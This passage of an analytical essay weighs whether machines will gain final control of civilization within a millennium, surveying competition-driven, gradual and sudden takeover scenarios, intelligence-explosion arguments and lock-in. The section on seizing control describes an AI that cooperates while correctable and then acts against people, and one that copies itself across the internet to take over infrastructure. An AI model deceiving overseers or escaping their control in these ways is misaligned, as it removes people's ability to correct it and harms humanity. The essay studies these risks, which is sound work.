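An advantage of about 0.7 percentage points a year is therefore enough to reach half within a thousand years. Most people would not notice an advantage that small in a decade.

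For control to pass to machines, machine-run firms would have to keep growing faster than human-run ones. A fast-growing company usually slows down once it has taken most of its market, but new machine-run firms could keep growing as older ones slowed. Human-run firms could catch up by copying their methods, but if that meant letting machines make the decisions, they would become machine-run too.

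Machine-run firms could produce a large share of output without machines being in control, because people might own those firms. People might not become poorer either. In the 3% case, if growth could continue that long, human-run firms would produce more than a million times as much as they do now by the time machine-run firms caught up.

### When competition overrides choice

Competition can also impose a future that hardly anyone wants. Guive Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and more malnourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farming societies therefore tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who had to migrate, die or take up farming. Stone Age people couldn't have agreed to stop this because they had no way to coordinate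 across the world.

Digital minds might evolve in a similar way. If their owners could copy and modify them freely, the versions most devoted to their work would multiply. Goals that didn't help them compete might disappear, just as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. A world run by such minds could end up far from what anyone intended, even if the first of them shared their makers' goals.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for communities to ignore their rivals. He suggests estimating the chance of each, assuming the previous ones are absent. Someone who gives each a 50% chance and thinks nothing else could stop competition must give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance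 of nearly 80%.

People sometimes agree to limit competition. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot over each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. Countries also agreed to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a fisherman who cheated could gain only some extra fish, whereas a country that let machines run its army might conquer its neighbors.

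Strong defenses would let a country refuse to compete. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, partly because it has nuclear weapons. A human-run country could protect itself the same way, but its weapons would have to keep working for centuries against rivals that might become thousands of times richer.

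Assadi also thinks that people today may be unusually free to ignore competition. They are rich enough to do some things inefficiently, and technology changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to displace all the others. Both conditions could end within a thousand years. Growth should slow once energy use reaches Earth's limit, which would give the most competitive institutions more time to displace the rest.

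### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose final control without anyone seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people taking part. *The Intelligence Curse* makes this argument about taxes and labor; Kulveit and colleagues extend it to force and culture. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives even a dictator some reason for restraint, but an automated army may never refuse. Until now, a harmful ideology has weakened the communities that adopted it, but if machines could spread it among themselves, it might survive however badly its human followers did.

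These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money lobbying for more automation. A government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then rely on it for money just as it stops needing their work. Solving the economic problem this way would therefore make it more important that the state keeps serving people.

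Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power. Each system could do what its users asked while the institutions using it stopped responding to people.

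The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that corrects it. People who see their influence shrinking can organize against the change. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that the trend could then split, reverse or change suddenly.

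He is probably right that humans wouldn't lose control smoothly. But the opposition would have to win while governments still needed people's cooperation, and then withstand competition from places where it had lost. Conflict might also speed up the loss of control, because a government that feared its own soldiers would have more reason to replace them with machines. One successful revolt wouldn't be enough over a thousand years unless people remained able to revolt again or found a way to make their victory last.

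### Seizing control, with or without an explosion

Machines might also take control before people had given most of it away. Developers could build a system without noticing that its aims differed from theirs. The system might cooperate while people could correct it, then act against them once they couldn't.

Many versions of this story rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, as I. J. Good predicted. Hanson told Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that such a takeover has less than a 1% chance of ending the world. One project would have to outgrow everyone else before they could react, and its priorities would have to change radically at the same time. He pointed out that corporations are already more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, yet none has taken over the world.

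*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent system could build its own economy from scratch, regardless of what everyone else was doing. In the comments, Hanson answers that a system becomes that superior only after growing explosively, so its superiority can't explain why its owners failed to notice the growth. Another commenter says that owners might miss the growth because they lack a good way to measure dangerous abilities. That could explain why they missed the early growth, but it doesn't show that the growth would be explosive.

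Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the assumption that a system could keep improving fast enough. He makes several points:

- Ideas get harder to find. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.
- Programs have bottlenecks too, so speeding up most of a program's steps may help little if one stays slow.
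- More computing power brings smaller gains in performance. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement.

Thorstad invited supporters of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. One candidate is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. But developers have also used exponentially more computing power to get AI to complete longer tasks, so the trend doesn't show that systems could keep improving at that pace by themselves.

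These are strong reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion that takes months, but they matter less over a thousand years. Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is much too slow for an explosion but well within a thousand years. Even if progress stopped near human level, machines that were cheaper and more numerous than people could still come to make most decisions.

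Machines could gain final control gradually or by seizing it, and neither route requires an intelligence explosion. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that gradual disempowerment doesn't require one. Tomasik thinks that a human-level system able to copy itself across the internet might take over enough infrastructure to control the world. Seizing control would be easier once people had handed most decisions to machines, because the machines would already run the banks and power stations they needed.

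But an explosion would leave less time to prepare. A Forethought newsletter, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, puts the chance that one starts within ten years at more than 1 in 3. It argues that if explosive industrial growth followed, many new ways to make a social order permanent would arrive in quick succession.

### Owners with obedient machines

Perhaps people could let machines do everything and still control them. Hanson points out that most useful computer programs are specialized tools with no general goals, so anyone worried about AI with goals could use AI without them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that a very capable tool would need only a small modification to become an agent. Companies already sell agents that can work through long tasks, but a system can plan a long task without seeking power for itself.

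Tomasik argues that a single agent, perhaps an AI, might eventually rule the world. Kings had to worry about rebellious servants, but whoever controls computers can reprogram them to want to obey. Defenders of human rule could use the same argument. A human parliament with such servants would be more secure than any government in history, and it could leave nearly every decision to machines and still overrule them whenever it liked.

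For human control of machines to last nine centuries, about 36 generations would have to maintain it. Some might neglect it, and others might give it up because they came to believe that machines deserved political rights or governed better. If the risk of losing control permanently were the same every year, it would have to be below about 0.08% a year, or 7% a century, for people to have a better than even chance of keeping control for 900 years.

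The risk of losing control might not stay constant. If it were 30% every century, people would have a 4% chance of keeping control for nine centuries. If it were 30% in the first century and then fell to zero because engineers had learned to make machines reliably obedient, people would have a 70% chance. Someone can therefore worry about the next hundred years and still think that people will probably be in charge in 3026.

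### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that people and organizations will stay in control, and that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest effects to take decades, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

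Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that ability alone doesn't give a system power. Someone has to connect it to a bank account or put it in charge of a factory, and institutions can do that slowly and with limits. But they present their view as a prediction about the foreseeable future. If AI took fifty years to spread through the economy, there would still be 950 years for control to shift.

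Each person could also supervise far more AI systems, and so supervise each one much less closely. If one person oversaw ten systems today and the number doubled every decade, that person's counterpart a century later would oversee about 10,000. According to a forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives can defer to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. Machines would then effectively make those decisions, although people would have final control.

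In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from gradual effects. A technology can spread slowly without being like earlier ones. Farming took thousands of years to displace foraging, but foragers still lost nearly all their land.

### Institutions that never forget

AGI might make human control last much longer than any past government did. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI, that institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Past institutions changed partly because their members died and their successors disagreed with them. An AGI system doesn't have to die, and if its goals drifted, the institution could restore it from an earlier copy.

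Keeping copies of the institution's goals makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose it stores them in ten places, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces any lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. But a war could destroy them together, and an error in the original goals would be in every copy.

The founders would therefore have to agree on what the machines' goals should be and get them right at the start. The institution would also need enough power to defeat outside rivals. If it met both conditions, it could last much longer than a thousand years. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that machines must eventually take control just because people are slower or less capable.

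It is less clear whether people would still be in control. Suppose machines enforced a constitution from 2100, and nobody living in 2900 could change it. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future, because people had decided what the machines would do. But if people have final control only while those alive can take their resources back, the machines would have final control in 2900. The founders could avoid this by letting each generation amend the constitution, but a later generation might then use that power to give control away.

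### People who become machines

People might also keep up by becoming machines, either by emulating their brains or by connecting them to computers. Hanson thinks there is a substantial chance that emulations will be the first human-level AI. An emulation would be a machine, but it might remember a human childhood and regard itself as the person whose brain was copied. If emulations held final control, the claim that AGI will dominate civilization would be true, but it would be odd to say that humanity had lost control to something else.

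Emulations would still compete with each other. Suppose one in a thousand lets its owners copy it as often as they like, and the number of these emulations doubles every year while the number of others stays the same. After ten years, they would make up about half the population. The future would then belong mostly to copies of a few people, selected for their willingness to be copied and perhaps to work without rest.

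A person who connected her brain to a computer might stay more recognizably human. But if the computer kept improving and her brain didn't, the computer would do a growing share of her thinking. After a few centuries, her brain might only approve the computer's recommendations, like the manager with 72 seconds for each one. She would keep final control only if she could still reject recommendations she didn't want.

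### Descendants or a catastrophe

Hanson thinks of AI as humanity's descendants. Values have changed so much over history that he doesn't think it very important for future minds to share his own. He mainly wants the future to contain a great many beings who find their lives about as meaningful as people always have, and who together grow in capacity and wisdom. In a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicts that biological humans "would do fine" as a whole, even though some AI-run ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup.

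Others consider the same loss of control a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if people lived as well as they do now, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its chosen ends. They add that in the worst cases people could go extinct. Hanania, who finds Hanson's view reassuring compared with the alternatives, still describes the coming machines as "our deformed and misshapen descendants".

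This disagreement is partly about what the machines would be like. Assadi mentions Nick Bostrom's extreme case, in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Such a civilization would fail Hanson's own test, since nobody in it would find life meaningful. Tomasik worries instead that machines might not care about preventing the suffering of less powerful creatures.

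Even if the machines were conscious and happy, people could disagree about whether they were a good replacement for humans. Hanson can point out that a forager from 20,000 years ago would have found modern values strange, and few people today think the world should have stayed as foragers wanted it. But modern people share much with foragers, including love for their children and grief when friends die, and machines might share neither. Someone who welcomed machine descendants could still object to a transition in which living people lost their homes or their lives.
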